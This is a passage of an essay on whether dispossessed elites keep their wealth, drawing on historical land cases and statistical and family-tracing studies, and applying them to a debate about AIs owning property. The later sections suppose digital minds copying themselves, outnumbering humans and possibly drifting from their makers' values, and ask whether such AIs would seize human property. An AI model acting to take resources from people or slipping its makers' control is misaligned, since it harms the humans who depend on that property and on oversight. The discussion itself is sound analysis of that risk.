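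Sharing a legal system with the newcomers seems to have helped landowners. Americans owned Mexican land grants and wanted the courts to uphold them, whereas hardly any white Georgians would have gained from upholding Cherokee title. This fits Assadi's view that humans would be safer if AIs held property under the same law. But a shared system works best for owners who can afford to use it. The Māori lost more land after the Native Land Court brought them into the British system than they had lost to confiscation.

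The Mexican case is less reassuring for human owners than it looks, because the newcomers there were a small minority for centuries and needed local rulers to do jobs they could not fill themselves. In the four other cases, settlers could soon fill the jobs themselves, and digital minds that copied themselves could do so faster than any settlers. A digital mind that had learned how to deal with humans could also share that skill with all its copies, whereas the Spanish nobles' intermediaries had skills that took a lifetime to learn.

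Disease makes four of these five cases look worse for the owners than numbers and technology alone would have. Epidemics had killed many Cherokees, Māori, Aboriginal Tasmanians and Mexicans, leaving fewer people to occupy and defend the land. Digital minds would not necessarily bring a similar loss of life. But the Californios suffered no such collapse, and even they were a small minority within two years of the discovery of gold.

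## Cross-country statistics on old elites after democratization

The case histories show how particular groups kept or lost their property, but not how often each outcome occurs. To find that out, economists and political scientists compare a hundred or more countries. Hardly any country has records of what its old elite owned before and after losing power, so they use indirect measures, such as taxes, public spending, income inequality and the area of land that governments took.

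### Democracy, taxes and inequality

The usual argument that democracy will cost the rich money is that most voters would gain from taxing income and sharing out the revenue equally. Suppose five voters earn 10, 10, 20, 30 and 130. A 10% income tax raises 20, so everyone gets 4 back. Four of the five voters gain, so the tax should pass easily. The more the richest voter earns, the more the others gain from taxing that income.

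Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson tested this reasoning in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), using data from 1960 to 2010. They found that democratization raises tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% to about 23%. But they found no robust effect on inequality.

Democratization may fail to reduce inequality for several reasons. The rich may gain control of the new democracy, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's models, or the middle class may direct the extra public spending to itself. Democracy may also open well-paid careers to people whom the old regime had excluded, and some of them then earn more than the rest, as the top tenth of Black South Africans did. Inequality tended to rise after democratization in countries where a few people owned most of the land, which fits the first explanation.

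The lack of a measured effect on inequality is weak evidence that old elites keep their wealth, because household surveys tend to miss the richest families and usually measure income rather than wealth.

### Constitutions that the old rulers wrote

Albertus and Menaldo argue that whether democracy redistributes depends on who wrote its constitution. They count a country as democratic if it elects its executive and legislature, has more than one party, and has seen power pass from one party to another. They call a democracy elite-biased if it inherited its constitution from a dictatorship, and popular if it wrote its own or revived one from an earlier democratic period. They count borderline cases as popular, including Portugal, whose 1976 constitution let a council of army officers act as a constitutional court.

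Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions from dictatorship to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy inherited its constitution from the dictatorship. This happened in 55% of the transitions before 1950 (18 of 33) and in 70% of those since.

Inherited constitutions can over-represent conservative districts, ban left-wing parties, shield former officials from prosecution or guarantee private property. Many also set a high threshold for amendments. Myanmar's generals reserved 25% of the seats in parliament for the army, just enough to block any amendment. They also kept their de facto power, and in 2021, after their allies lost a second election heavily, they seized the government by force.

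#### What the comparison found

Albertus and Menaldo use a method called fixed effects, which mainly compares each country with itself at other times. Suppose government spending rises from 20% to 21% of national income when one country becomes an elite-biased democracy, and from 30% to 33% when another becomes a popular democracy. Albertus and Menaldo would compare the rise of 1 point with the rise of 3, ignoring the large permanent gap between the two countries. They also remove changes that affected all countries in the same year, such as a world recession, and control for income per person, population, trade and other factors.

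The table gives the estimated differences in percentage points of national income. The figures for government size cover 151 countries from 1950 to 2006, while those for social spending and progressive taxes begin in the 1970s and cover fewer countries. Progressive taxes here are taxes on income, profits and capital gains.

| | Popular democracy compared with autocracy | Elite-biased democracy compared with popular democracy | Elite-biased democracy compared with autocracy |
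|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of government** | +0.88 | −1.78 | −0.90 |
| **Social spending** | +0.28 (could be chance) | −0.51 | −0.23 (could be chance) |
| **Progressive taxes** | +0.22 (could be chance) | −0.58 | −0.36 |

The middle column contains the main result. Its estimate for government size is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.4 points. The interval for social spending runs from almost zero to about 1 point.

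The last column gives only fragile support to the bolder claim that an old elite can do better under a democracy it designed than under dictatorship. When Albertus and Menaldo also control for the kind of regime that came before, such as a military or one-party dictatorship, elite-biased democracies still have smaller governments than popular ones. But the governments of elite-biased democracies are now 3.4 points larger than those of autocracies, instead of 0.9 points smaller.

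Each of these differences is too small to determine whether a group stays rich. If an old elite received 30% of national income and would otherwise have paid the whole 0.58 points of extra tax, the constitution would save it about 2% of its income, far less than it could lose in a single land reform.

#### Strong elites or strong constitutions

Old rulers can impose a constitution only if they are still strong when they leave, and a group with a loyal army, rich allies and a well-organized party might keep taxes low whatever the constitution said. Fixed effects account for a country's permanent features, but not for how strong its old elite was at the transition. Albertus and Menaldo's controls for the previous regime help, but they are crude, because one dictatorship may collapse after losing a war while another of the same type hands over power on its own terms.

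*Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (2014), by Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich and Per Pettersson-Lidbom, comes closer to an experiment. It compares Swedish local governments in the 1920s and 1930s just above and just below a population threshold. Places above the threshold had to elect a council, while smaller ones could govern themselves through open meetings. Places close to the threshold should have been similar in other ways, but those with open meetings spent 40 to 60% less on welfare for the poor, probably because a landowner or employer could watch how people voted. Political rules can therefore matter a great deal even when the elites are equally strong, though this study concerns welfare budgets in small places, not national constitutions.

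Albertus and Menaldo's estimate for government size uses 4,080 yearly observations, but the 80 inherited constitutions come from only 49 countries, with five each from Argentina and Peru.

Their labels also don't measure how well a constitution protects property. Albertus and Menaldo count Italy from 1947, Spain from 1978 and Bulgaria from 1991 as popular democracies because each replaced its inherited constitution, but they also say that all three new constitutions strengthened property rights. An owner in one of these countries might pay higher taxes and still be safer from expropriation.

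### How long the old rulers' terms last

By 2006, democracies had annulled 26 of the 80 constitutions they inherited. They never amended 36 of the 80, although they annulled some of those 36. Albertus and Menaldo found only 12 major amendments that reduced the old elite's advantages.

Albertus and Menaldo estimate that the death of the last dictator raises the rate at which democracies amend or annul these constitutions by 156%. Suppose a constitution has a 4% chance of changing each year while the dictator is alive. After the dictator dies, the yearly chance would be about 10%, and the chance that the constitution stays unchanged for another ten years would fall from about two in three to about one in three.

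Their explanation is that former dictators and their close allies have the most to fear from prosecution, and that the rest of the old elite rallies around them. Some constitutions gave these people seats in parliament for life. As a check, Albertus and Menaldo looked at caretaker leaders who had held office for less than a year to organize elections, and found that these leaders' deaths had no clear effect.

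A dictator's death mattered mostly when the economy was also doing badly. Neither a death in good times nor a slump while the dictator was alive had a clear effect. But these results rest on about 350 yearly observations and include minor amendments as well as major ones. Chile doesn't fit the pattern well. It abolished its appointed senators and reduced the army's political role in 2005, a year before the former dictator Augusto Pinochet died, although he had left the Senate by then. Chileans voted down proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so they still live under an amended version of Pinochet's.

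Spending rose sharply after elite-biased democracies amended their constitutions. Compared with those that had made no changes, their governments were larger by 3.3 points of national income, their social spending was higher by 3.8 points and their progressive taxes were higher by 2.2. They also spent more than popular democracies. Discussing a similar result for voting rights, Albertus and Menaldo suggest that only well-organized movements manage to amend these constitutions. If so, much of the extra spending may be due to those movements and not to the new wording.

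An inherited constitution thus seems to protect the people who negotiated it better than it protects their heirs. The pensions of India's princes followed a similar pattern.

### Land reform under dictators and democrats

*On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) explains that democracies typically redistribute income through yearly taxes and transfers, and leave the ownership of assets mostly unchanged. Dictatorships redistribute less often, but when they do, they may seize the assets themselves, such as a landowner's farm.

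A tax increase can cost a landowner as much as having land seized. If a farm earns 5 a year and the government raises the tax on it from 30% to 50%, the owner's income falls from 3.5 to 2.5. Losing two-sevenths of the land without compensation, at the old tax rate, would reduce it by the same amount. A later government can reverse the tax increase, but to return the land it would have to evict the new owners.

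Albertus (2015) used data going back to 1900 in *Autocracy and Redistribution* and found that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies. The chapter *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (2015) argues that land reform is likely when rulers don't depend on landowners for support and few institutions can stop them. Such rulers can use land reform to weaken rivals who might finance a coup and to show loyalty to the people who brought the regime to power. In a democracy, landowners may be able to persuade the legislature to withhold money, officials to delay the reform or judges to strike down the law.

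Outside Latin America, 45 countries redistributed land in 54 episodes after 1900, according to *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* (2015). Both conditions held in more than 80% of these episodes, and most of the others were minor. In Latin America, Peru's generals took an especially large share of the land. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* reports that they expropriated about 15,000 properties, or 45% of the country's farmland, between 1968 and 1980.

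Albertus's early draft *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America* found that land policy also varied more under authoritarian rule than under democracy between 1951 and 1990. Some juntas protected large estates and others broke them up. Albertus argues that this uncertainty gave landowners a reason to prefer democracy and voters a reason not to demand too much from them.

Chile fits this theory least well. Its elected governments took nearly 10 million hectares of land between 1965 and 1973 and paid mostly in long-term bonds. The military regime that overthrew the last of these governments returned roughly 30% of the land.

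#### A dispute about counting

Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, reached a different conclusion from Albertus. They assembled data on 372 major land reform laws in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010, and found that transitions to democracy made reforms favouring the poor more likely. They found a similar effect for transitions to autocracy, but mainly with one statistical method.

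The two sides probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Albertus's early draft measured the area of private land that governments expropriated, whereas Bhattacharya and colleagues counted laws. A democracy that passes three modest laws therefore adds more to their total than a junta that seizes half the country's farmland at once. But their result also held when they looked at whether governments had carried out the laws, so the democratic laws were not merely symbolic.

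Bagnall's *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (2025) helps reconcile the two findings by distinguishing two kinds of land reform. It covers 123 reforms in 101 developing countries between 1945 and 2020 and classifies 86 as market-oriented, meaning that they relied on voluntary transfers and protected property rights. The other 37 were state-oriented and involved expropriation, collective farms or land allocated by officials. Market-oriented reforms cluster around transitions to democracy, and state-oriented ones are concentrated in dictatorships.

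If this is right, owners in a new democracy are quite likely to face land reform but have a good chance of being able to sell. Democracy may not be the only reason they can sell. Bagnall also links market-oriented reforms to aid donors' conditions, and donors were pressing for free markets in the 1990s, when many countries happened to be democratizing.

Dictators may also take land to stay in power rather than to help the poor. In a model by Davies, an autocrat gives some land to farmers to reduce their opposition and some to members of the elite to keep their support. Such a reform is more likely to increase inequality if land was already very unequally distributed. A landowner without the right political connections could lose everything even if landowners as a class did well.

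Land reform also seems to affect which policies later democracies adopt. *Citizen Empowerment Through Land Reform* (Jimenez-Ayora, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of past land reforms to measure how far a country had reduced its elite's de facto power. It finds that democratization led to policies that benefited the general population mainly where many land reforms had already taken place. This supports the idea that democratization weakens an old elite most when the elite has already lost its land. However, countries that carried out many reforms may have had stronger popular movements to begin with, which could also explain the policies.

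### War, inheritance taxes and violent shocks

An inheritance tax is one of the few taxes aimed at old fortunes, so it is a good test of what voters do with their power. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected the top inheritance tax rates of 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they found little evidence that extending the vote raised these rates, but found that fighting a war with a mass army raised them a lot.

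France shows why the vote alone might not have been enough to bring high inheritance taxes. It had universal male suffrage from 1848, but until 1901 it taxed what children inherited from their parents at only about 1%. Britain doubled its top rate of death duty from 20% to 40% between 1914 and 1919.

Scheve and Stasavage explain this in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). In their view, most voters support heavy taxes on the rich when they think the state has favoured the rich, not just because the rich have more. Voters could accuse governments of this when they conscripted millions of young men while owners profited from war contracts, and politicians demanded that wealth be conscripted as well as labour. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that such taxes will return, because modern armies need far fewer soldiers.

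Most of their evidence comes from the two world wars, which also brought inflation, huge debts, stronger unions and fear of revolution. It is difficult to separate the effect of the sense of unfairness from the effects of these other changes. Sweden steeply raised its taxes on large fortunes in the 1930s and 1940s without fighting in either war. Top tax rates are also set in law and don't measure what families actually pay.

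In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the much broader argument that only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced inequality since the Stone Age: mass-mobilization war, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. In Japan, for example, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945.

The economic historian Guido Alfani has shown that even a terrible epidemic does not always reduce inequality. The fourteenth-century Black Death reduced it in Italy, partly by splitting estates among many heirs. The plague of 1630 killed perhaps a third of the people in the north but changed inequality little. By then rich families had learned to write wills that kept their property undivided.

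*Richer and More Equal* (2024), by the economist Daniel Waldenström, raises a more fundamental objection. Around 1910 the richest 1% owned more than half of all private wealth in much of Western Europe, and by the 1980s they owned about a fifth. Waldenström attributes most of this fall to ordinary families buying homes and saving for pensions, rather than to the destruction of large fortunes. If he is right, the share of the rich fell mainly through dilution, as other people's wealth grew. Neutral Sweden followed much the same path as countries that fought, though Scheidel replies that Sweden also armed itself and raised taxes under the threat of war.

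Scheidel and Waldenström may each be right about a different period. War, inflation and emergency taxes ruined many French and German rentiers before 1950. But those shocks cannot easily explain why the richest people's share of wealth kept falling in the peaceful decades that followed, when their wealth was growing again but other people's was growing faster.

### The case-history countries in the data

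Several of the best-known cases are missing from these statistics. Albertus and Menaldo use South Africa as their first example of a democracy designed by the old elite, but it isn't on their list of 122 transitions, presumably because they require power to pass between parties and the African National Congress has held the presidency since 1994. Algeria and Zimbabwe aren't on the list either. Their guarantees failed under governments that Albertus and Menaldo classify as autocratic, so those failures don't count against elite-biased constitutions. Leaving out such cases probably makes inherited constitutions look more protective than they are.

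India and Britain count as popular democracies, although India's constitution guaranteed the princes' pensions and most of Britain's largest landed estates survived. Sweden counts as elite-biased until 1974, but much of its great rise in public spending came before then.

Albertus's theory, which predicts land reform where rulers do not depend on landlords and few institutions can stop them, fits the case histories better. Both conditions held for the Soviet authorities in East Germany, the American occupiers of Japan and the Chinese Nationalists in Taiwan. They also held in Zimbabwe in 2000, but the government there had reshaped the courts itself, so the courts' weakness was partly a result of the decision to take the farms, not just a condition that allowed it.

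Scheidel's thesis is about inequality in a whole society, but an old elite can lose its position even if inequality doesn't fall. The Swedish nobility declined this way before 1900, mostly in peacetime, as other people's fortunes grew. Inequality statistics would not show most of this change, because they don't track families.

None of these datasets records what owners could buy with their compensation. The Irish landlords who sold for cash and the Japanese landlords who received depreciating yen would both count as owners compensated in a land reform.

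## Families traced across the loss of wealth

Inequality statistics don't track families, so researchers who want to know what became of an old elite have to follow particular families through the loss of their wealth, preferably for two or three generations.

### How to follow a family

Researchers can look for the same person in successive censuses, using name, age and place of birth. This fails for people with common names, such as John Smith, and for people whose names the clerk misspelled. Researchers can also survey living people and ask what their grandparents owned or how the government classified them. Probate records give direct figures for the wealth a person left at death, and England and Wales have kept a central index of them since 1858.

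Researchers can use rare surnames to trace families without a family tree. PsyPost describes a study of people with names such as Bunduck, Cheslyn and Conyngham. If only a few dozen people have a name, most of them are probably related, so a researcher can compare the average Cheslyn who died in the 1870s with the average Cheslyn who died in the 1990s.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. A dispossessed landowner's grandson who becomes a doctor has done well compared with a labourer's grandson, but he may still be much poorer than the grandson of an equally rich man who lost nothing.

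### American slaveholders and their sons

In 1860 enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the American South, although only 21% of white households owned slaves. Emancipation ended the owners' claims without compensation, except in the District of Columbia. Between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) traced these families in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*. They began with about 976,000 white Southern household heads in the 1860 census and 1.75 million of their sons. They found about 200,000 of the heads again in 1870, 350,000 of the sons in 1900, and 130,000 grandsons in 1940. The match rate of about 20% for heads and sons is normal for censuses of that period.

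They compared slaveholders with other white Southerners who had been equally rich in 1860 but held more of their wealth in land, buildings or business. They could not identify every slaveholder, so they mostly inferred slaveholding from surnames. In a given county, families called Barksdale might typically have owned many people and families called Bentley few. As a check, they looked at the 1850s, when the price of enslaved people doubled, and found that families with slaveholder surnames had gained more than equally rich families. In the 1860s, the families with slaveholder surnames lost more than the others.

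At the 95th percentile of wealth, families with slaveholder surnames were about 15% poorer in 1870 than families without them that had been equally rich. This understates slaveholders' losses, because a surname is an imperfect guide to who held slaves. About 40% of the families with slaveholder surnames matched the official list of slaveholders, against 20% of the others. Researchers can find only about half of true matches, so the real shares were probably 80% and 40%. A difference of 40 percentage points in slaveholding went with a 15% difference in wealth, which implies that a slaveholder was about 38% poorer in 1870 than a man who had been equally rich but owned no slaves.

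About half of all wealth at the time came from inheritance, so smaller inheritances alone should have left slaveholders' sons 5 to 8% poorer than their counterparts in 1900. Ager and colleagues found no such gap. Among families from the richest tenth, slaveholders' sons were if anything slightly ahead. A separate comparison of only men on the official list gave a similar result. Those who had owned 18 or more people were 20% poorer in 1870 than men who had been equally rich but had owned one, but their sons had caught up by 1900.

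However, the 1900 census did not record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived, using the median 1870 wealth of people in the same occupation and area. A farmer who inherited 1,000 acres gets the same figure as a farmer in the same county who inherited 100. The method does detect the fathers' losses when applied to them in 1870, but it is better evidence that the sons regained their fathers' standing than their fathers' fortunes.

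The data on the grandsons come from the 1940 census, which recorded education. In the 2019 draft, grandsons from likely slaveholding families were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school than the grandsons of equally rich men, and 2 to 5 points more likely to have a white-collar job, but they did not report higher wages. The published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), is more cautious, describing the sons as having "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons as having converged with their counterparts.

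#### The loss that did last

The slaveholders' sons caught up with other rich white Southerners, who had also become much poorer. Between 1860 and 1870, land prices fell by 60% in the Deep South and by 15% in the rest of the South.

Ager and colleagues also compared Southerners with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. By 1870, Southerners unlikely to have owned slaves were about 40% poorer than those Northerners in the middle of the wealth distribution and about 60% poorer at the top. Likely slaveholders near the top were more than 70% poorer. In 1900 the sons of the probable non-slaveholders were still 12 to 26% behind by the occupational measure, and in 1940 the grandsons worked in occupations that paid 6 to 10% less. The extra disadvantage from having owned slaves had disappeared by 1900, but the disadvantage from living in the South lasted for three generations, so a family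 could recover more easily from losing an asset than from staying in a region whose economy had fallen behind.

### What the slaveholders passed on

Inherited talent is not a convincing explanation for the recovery of slaveholders' sons, because the comparison families had been just as successful by 1860. In the towns, many of those families were merchants and manufacturers, who presumably knew as much about business. Urban slaveholders lost the most, up to 35%, and their sons still caught up. Experience in controlling a workforce is not convincing either, since sons also recovered in counties that grew little cotton and in families that had owned only a few people. Slaveholding families also did not have fewer children to share the inheritance.

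Ager and colleagues think social networks are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, and into families that had lost less than their own. Their wives' families had been 5 to 10% richer in 1860 than the families of comparable men's wives. A well-placed father-in-law could offer a job, or lend money when Southern banks could not. Edward Copelan of Greene County, Georgia, whose planter family had lost much of its wealth, started again as a clerk and became a successful merchant.

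The evidence on marriage is indirect, though. The census did not name a wife's father, so Ager and colleagues inferred his wealth from her first name, state of birth and age. For example, if girls named Lavinia who were born in Georgia in the late 1850s tended to have rich fathers, the researchers assumed that a wife with the same name, birthplace and age did too. This method can show an average tendency but not who lent money to whom.

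Historians' figures on Southern industrialists also conflict. Dwight Billings found that more than 60% of North Carolina's textile-mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families. An older study of 254 industrialists, which the historian C. Vann Woodward used to argue that the war had ruined the planters, found that about 80% had parents who owned no slaves. But about 79% of white Southern households had owned no slaves, so by this count slaveholders' sons became industrialists about as often as the sons of other white Southerners, which points to neither the planters' ruin nor their dominance.

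The slaveholders also had two advantages unrelated to talent or marriage: most kept their land, and their class regained political control, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the South. To keep Black labour cheap, Southern governments passed laws against vagrancy and against luring away another employer's workers. These advantages limit the comparison with groups that never regained power.

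Georgia's 1832 lottery of Cherokee land tests the opposite case, in which families gained wealth. Bleakley and Ferrie compared winners with losers, who differed only by luck, and found that the winners' extra wealth did not carry over to their children. Together with the evidence that losing slave wealth did little lasting harm to families that kept their connections, this suggests that property accounts for less of a family's persistence than it seems to.

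Losing wealth may still harm a family. Ager and colleagues cite a study by Martins, Cilliers and Fourie of slaveholders in the Cape Colony, now part of South Africa, whom Britain only partly compensated when it abolished slavery. The sons of those who received less for their losses died younger.

### China's landlords and their grandchildren

China's Communists tried to remove the advantages that the American slaveholders kept. Around 1950, officials sorted rural households into classes such as landlord, rich peasant and poor peasant, and took the landlords' land without payment. Common estimates of the number of landlords killed range from one to two million. The survivors' children inherited the class label, which could keep them out of universities, the army and good jobs. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the government stopped university entrance exams, and Red Guards searched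 the homes of people with bad labels for hidden deeds and valuables.

*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) linked archival records from before and during the revolution to modern household surveys and the census. It found that the revolutions removed most of the old elite's economic advantage by the next generation, but that the elite's grandchildren earn 17% more than people from non-elite households. A later version of the paper put the gap at 16% and found that the grandchildren also had about 11% more schooling.

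The 16% advantage is over everyone outside the old elite, so it is a much weaker recovery than the slaveholders' sons achieved. A landlord family might have had ten times the wealth of its neighbours in 1945. Its grandchildren earn somewhat better salaries but own none of the land, which still belongs to village collectives or the state.

Schooling could explain a large part of the income gap. If the average person had eight years of it and each extra year raised income by 10%, then 11% more schooling, about 0.9 years, would account for roughly 9 of the 16 percentage points. Parents who had been to school could teach their children at home when the schools would not, and officials could not confiscate their knowledge. Alesina and colleagues also found that kinship networks had survived, and that the grandchildren valued education and hard work more than other people did and objected less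 to inequality. The survey answers on values are the hardest to interpret, because people who earn more may come to believe that hard work pays.

The timing supports the view that the families had kept something useful that they could not profit from for a while. The exams returned in 1977, the government removed most class labels in 1979, and private business slowly became legal. An educated family could gain little from its knowledge in 1970 and a great deal in 2000. Hidden gold or silver may have helped a few families, but after so many searches it could hardly explain the gap.

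### Other regimes that replaced an elite

Something similar had happened earlier in China, when the Ming dynasty fell in 1644 after rebellions and a Manchu invasion that devastated parts of the country. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) used genealogies from central China to compare families hit harder by the collapse with families hit less hard. The elite families lost influence immediately, but their descendants regained it under the new Qing dynasty.

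The families recovered largely by turning to careers in the civil service. The Qing kept the old examination system, so families that knew how to prepare their sons for the exams had a skill that the conquerors still rewarded. Shiue and Keller also found that families more exposed to the destruction passed on the habit of studying for exams more strongly. Although the families recovered, regions that suffered more destruction stayed worse off, as the American South did after 1865.

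Hungary had a communist government that favoured the children of workers from 1949 to 1989, and a market economy afterwards. *Social mobility and political regimes* (Bukowski, Clark and colleagues, 2022) used surnames to track the descendants of the eighteenth-century nobility through both periods. They were still privileged in 1949 and later, and social mobility was about equally slow under both systems, although the membership of the political elite changed quickly. The descendants had lost their estates and power but still entered the educated professions at a high rate, presumably because a communist state also needed doctors and engineers.

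Sweden is a weaker test because its nobles never lost their land in this way. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that noble surnames are still much more common among Swedish lawyers and doctors than in the general population, which shows slow decline rather than recovery.

### English surnames and the rate of decline

A family that loses its fortune would probably have lost some of its lead anyway, so researchers need to know how fast rich families usually decline. Clark and Cummins (2015) estimated this in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, using the probate records of 18,869 people with rare surnames. They found that families' wealth was still correlated five generations apart, although taxes on large estates had reached 80% over that period.

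The usual measure is the intergenerational elasticity. If it is 0.5, a family that is 10% richer than average can expect its children to be about 5% richer than average. Most studies that compare individual parents and children put it well below 0.7. An earlier version of the paper, *Intergenerational mobility in England, 1858-2012*, estimated an underlying elasticity of 0.70 to 0.75 for the whole period. The difference matters more with each generation, as it does for a group of families that begins with ten times the average wealth:

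| Generations later | Wealth if the elasticity is 0.72 | Wealth if the elasticity is 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 times average | 2.7 times average |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.03 |

Clark and Cummins reconcile their estimate with the lower ones by separating a family's underlying standing from luck. A man may be rich because of one good investment, or poor because he gave his money away. Suppose luck accounts for 40% of the variation in people's wealth and does not pass to their children, while underlying standing has an elasticity of 0.72. A study of individual fathers and sons would then find an elasticity of 0.72 × 0.6, or about 0.43. When researchers average everyone with the same surname, luck mostly cancels out and they find 0.72.

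The sociologists Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan argue that this method can overstate persistence, because surname averages measure how slowly groups converge rather than individual families. Surnames can indicate a region, a religion or an ethnic background. Suppose differences between surnames account for a tenth of the variation in wealth and persist at a rate of 0.75, while differences among people with the same surname account for the rest and persist at 0.4. Persistence across the whole population would then be about 0.43, but surname averages would give 0.75.

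Both explanations predict the same numbers, so the surname data alone can't show which is right. The criticism matters less for a question about declining groups, because the aim there is to measure the persistence of groups. But it does undermine the claim that families carry a heritable competence that survives any change of regime, since a group may also persist because its members keep living in the same prosperous towns and hiring each other's children.

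Clark and Cummins found similar persistence over a much longer period among Oxford and Cambridge students with rare surnames from 1170 to 2012. According to PsyPost, they concluded that mobility in modern England is not much greater than before the Industrial Revolution.

### British peers at death

Britain's hereditary peers are easier to trace than most elites because they have titles. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found probate values for 3,074 of the 4,014 peers who died in those years. They adjusted these values both for inflation, to see whether peers became poorer, and for national income per person, to see whether peers' wealth kept pace with average income.

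The peers became much poorer but stayed rich. In an article for The Conversation, Bond and Morton write that their average wealth fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later, both in today's money. In every decade the median peer still left more than £1 million in 2018 prices. A single year's average can mislead because one death can dominate it. The highest yearly average, £70.5 million, was for 2016, when the sixth Duke of Westminster died leaving more than £600 million.

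Bond and Morton date the start of the decline to after the First World War, later than historians who blame cheap grain from the 1870s onward. Peers who inherited their titles after about 1922 left much less than those who inherited earlier, and the top rate of death duty had doubled in 1919. Their previous article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates serious decline to the Second World War. The two dates may be compatible, since a man who inherited in 1922 might well have died in the 1940s or 1950s, and the loss would appear in the probate records only after his death.

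Bond and Morton's figures are less convincing on land because they leave out land and other assets in family settlements, which let an heir use the income but not freely sell the property. Most great families held their estates this way. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices, but a measure that omits most of the land could easily miss one. They reply that income from settled land would eventually show up in an heir's personal wealth. This is partly true, but a family could lose a lot of settled land before the heir's personal wealth clearly reflected it.

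Peers' wealth closely followed that of the richest 1% of the population, falling at least in proportion when that group's share of national wealth fell. This suggests that peers in twentieth-century Britain lost wealth more because they were rich than because they were aristocrats. Between the wars, businessmen with new titles were much richer than the old landed peers and kept the average peer's wealth up, which hid the older families' decline. The gap between the two groups later disappeared because the new fortunes shrank faster.

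Some of the apparent loss was also tax avoidance. Peers who died when death duties were high left smaller estates, even after Bond and Morton allowed for the general decline of the rich. Anything a peer had given away early or put in a trust would be missing from his probate record. Neil Cummins estimates that hidden wealth of this kind accounts for 20 to 32% of the fall in wealth among the richest Britons up to 1992. Unlike China's landlords, the peers therefore passed on a lot of property that the tax authorities did not reach.

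### People missing from the records

All these studies follow only families whose descendants researchers could find. A Chinese landlord who died childless in 1951 has no grandchildren to survey, and the grandchildren of one who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong are missing from mainland samples. Suppose 100 elite families would each have had one grandchild, but ten of the families died out in the revolution. If the other 90 grandchildren earn 16% more than average and the missing ten count as earning zero, the advantage of the original 100 families falls to about 4%. Counting the missing grandchildren as zero is harsh, but a landlord deciding in 1948 whether to stay would have had good reason to include the risk that his family would die out.

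Emigration could bias the results in either direction. If the richest and best-educated families emigrated, the people who stayed would make the old elite look less resilient than it was. If mainly people with no prospects emigrated, the old elite would look more resilient than it was. Genealogies have a similar problem, because prosperous branches of a family were more likely to pay for one.

The American data also have this problem, but to a lesser degree. Ager and colleagues found that the men they could link were on average 6 percentile ranks richer in 1860 than those they couldn't, so they gave more weight to linked men who resembled the missing ones. They also repeated the analysis without the fathers and sons most likely to have fought, and the results barely changed. A title and the main estate normally pass to the eldest son, so probate studies of peers don't show how his brothers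 and sisters fared.

### Property, skills and the new economy

The strongest evidence that families recover through something other than property comes from communist China and Hungary, where governments took almost everything these families owned. In both countries, and under the Qing, the descendants did well in occupations that rewarded education. The American evidence is more mixed, because the slaveholders kept their land and their class regained political power. British peers needed no such recovery, because they never lost most of their property at once.

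Skills and connections survive expropriation because they are hard to seize, but their value depends on the new rulers and the new economy. A Ming family's knowledge of the classics was worth a lot only as long as the Qing filled offices by examination, and it would have been worth much less after the Qing abolished the exams in 1905. Ruined families linked by marriage can lend each other money only if some of them kept part of their wealth. Humans could recover in this way only if their work were still worth paying for.

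Recovery also came too late for most of the people who had lost the property. A Chinese landlord who was 40 in 1950 would have been 69 when the government removed his class label. If he had lived on rents and had no trade, his grandchildren's later salaries did not support him during those years.

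## The argument that taking human property would frighten other owners

Ruined families could recover when someone would still pay for their skills, but humans whose work had lost its value would have to keep what they already owned. Assadi argues that they could, because AIs that owned property would fear the precedent set by taking it. He made this argument in an essay last edited in January 2026, and Filan questioned him about it at length the following month. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs, so his employer gains if AI development continues.

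Under Assadi's proposal, AIs with lasting goals could earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. People could no longer own these AIs, but they could keep their land and their shares in companies. Assadi expects AIs to do all the work eventually and humans to live on income from their property. He also thinks the proposal would lead companies to build better-behaved AIs, because they would recover their training costs only if the AIs chose to hand over some of their wages. Filan replied that if companies could build such AIs, property rights would hardly be needed for safety. Assadi agreed that property rights would matter much less in that case, but he expects later generations of AIs to drift away from the values of the first.

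### Property as a focal point

A focal point is a choice that people make because each expects the others to make it. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to look there. Assadi thinks property works the same way. Owners respect each other's claims because they expect everyone else to, and they all lose if that expectation fails. They don't have to like each other, trade with each other or be equally strong for this to work.

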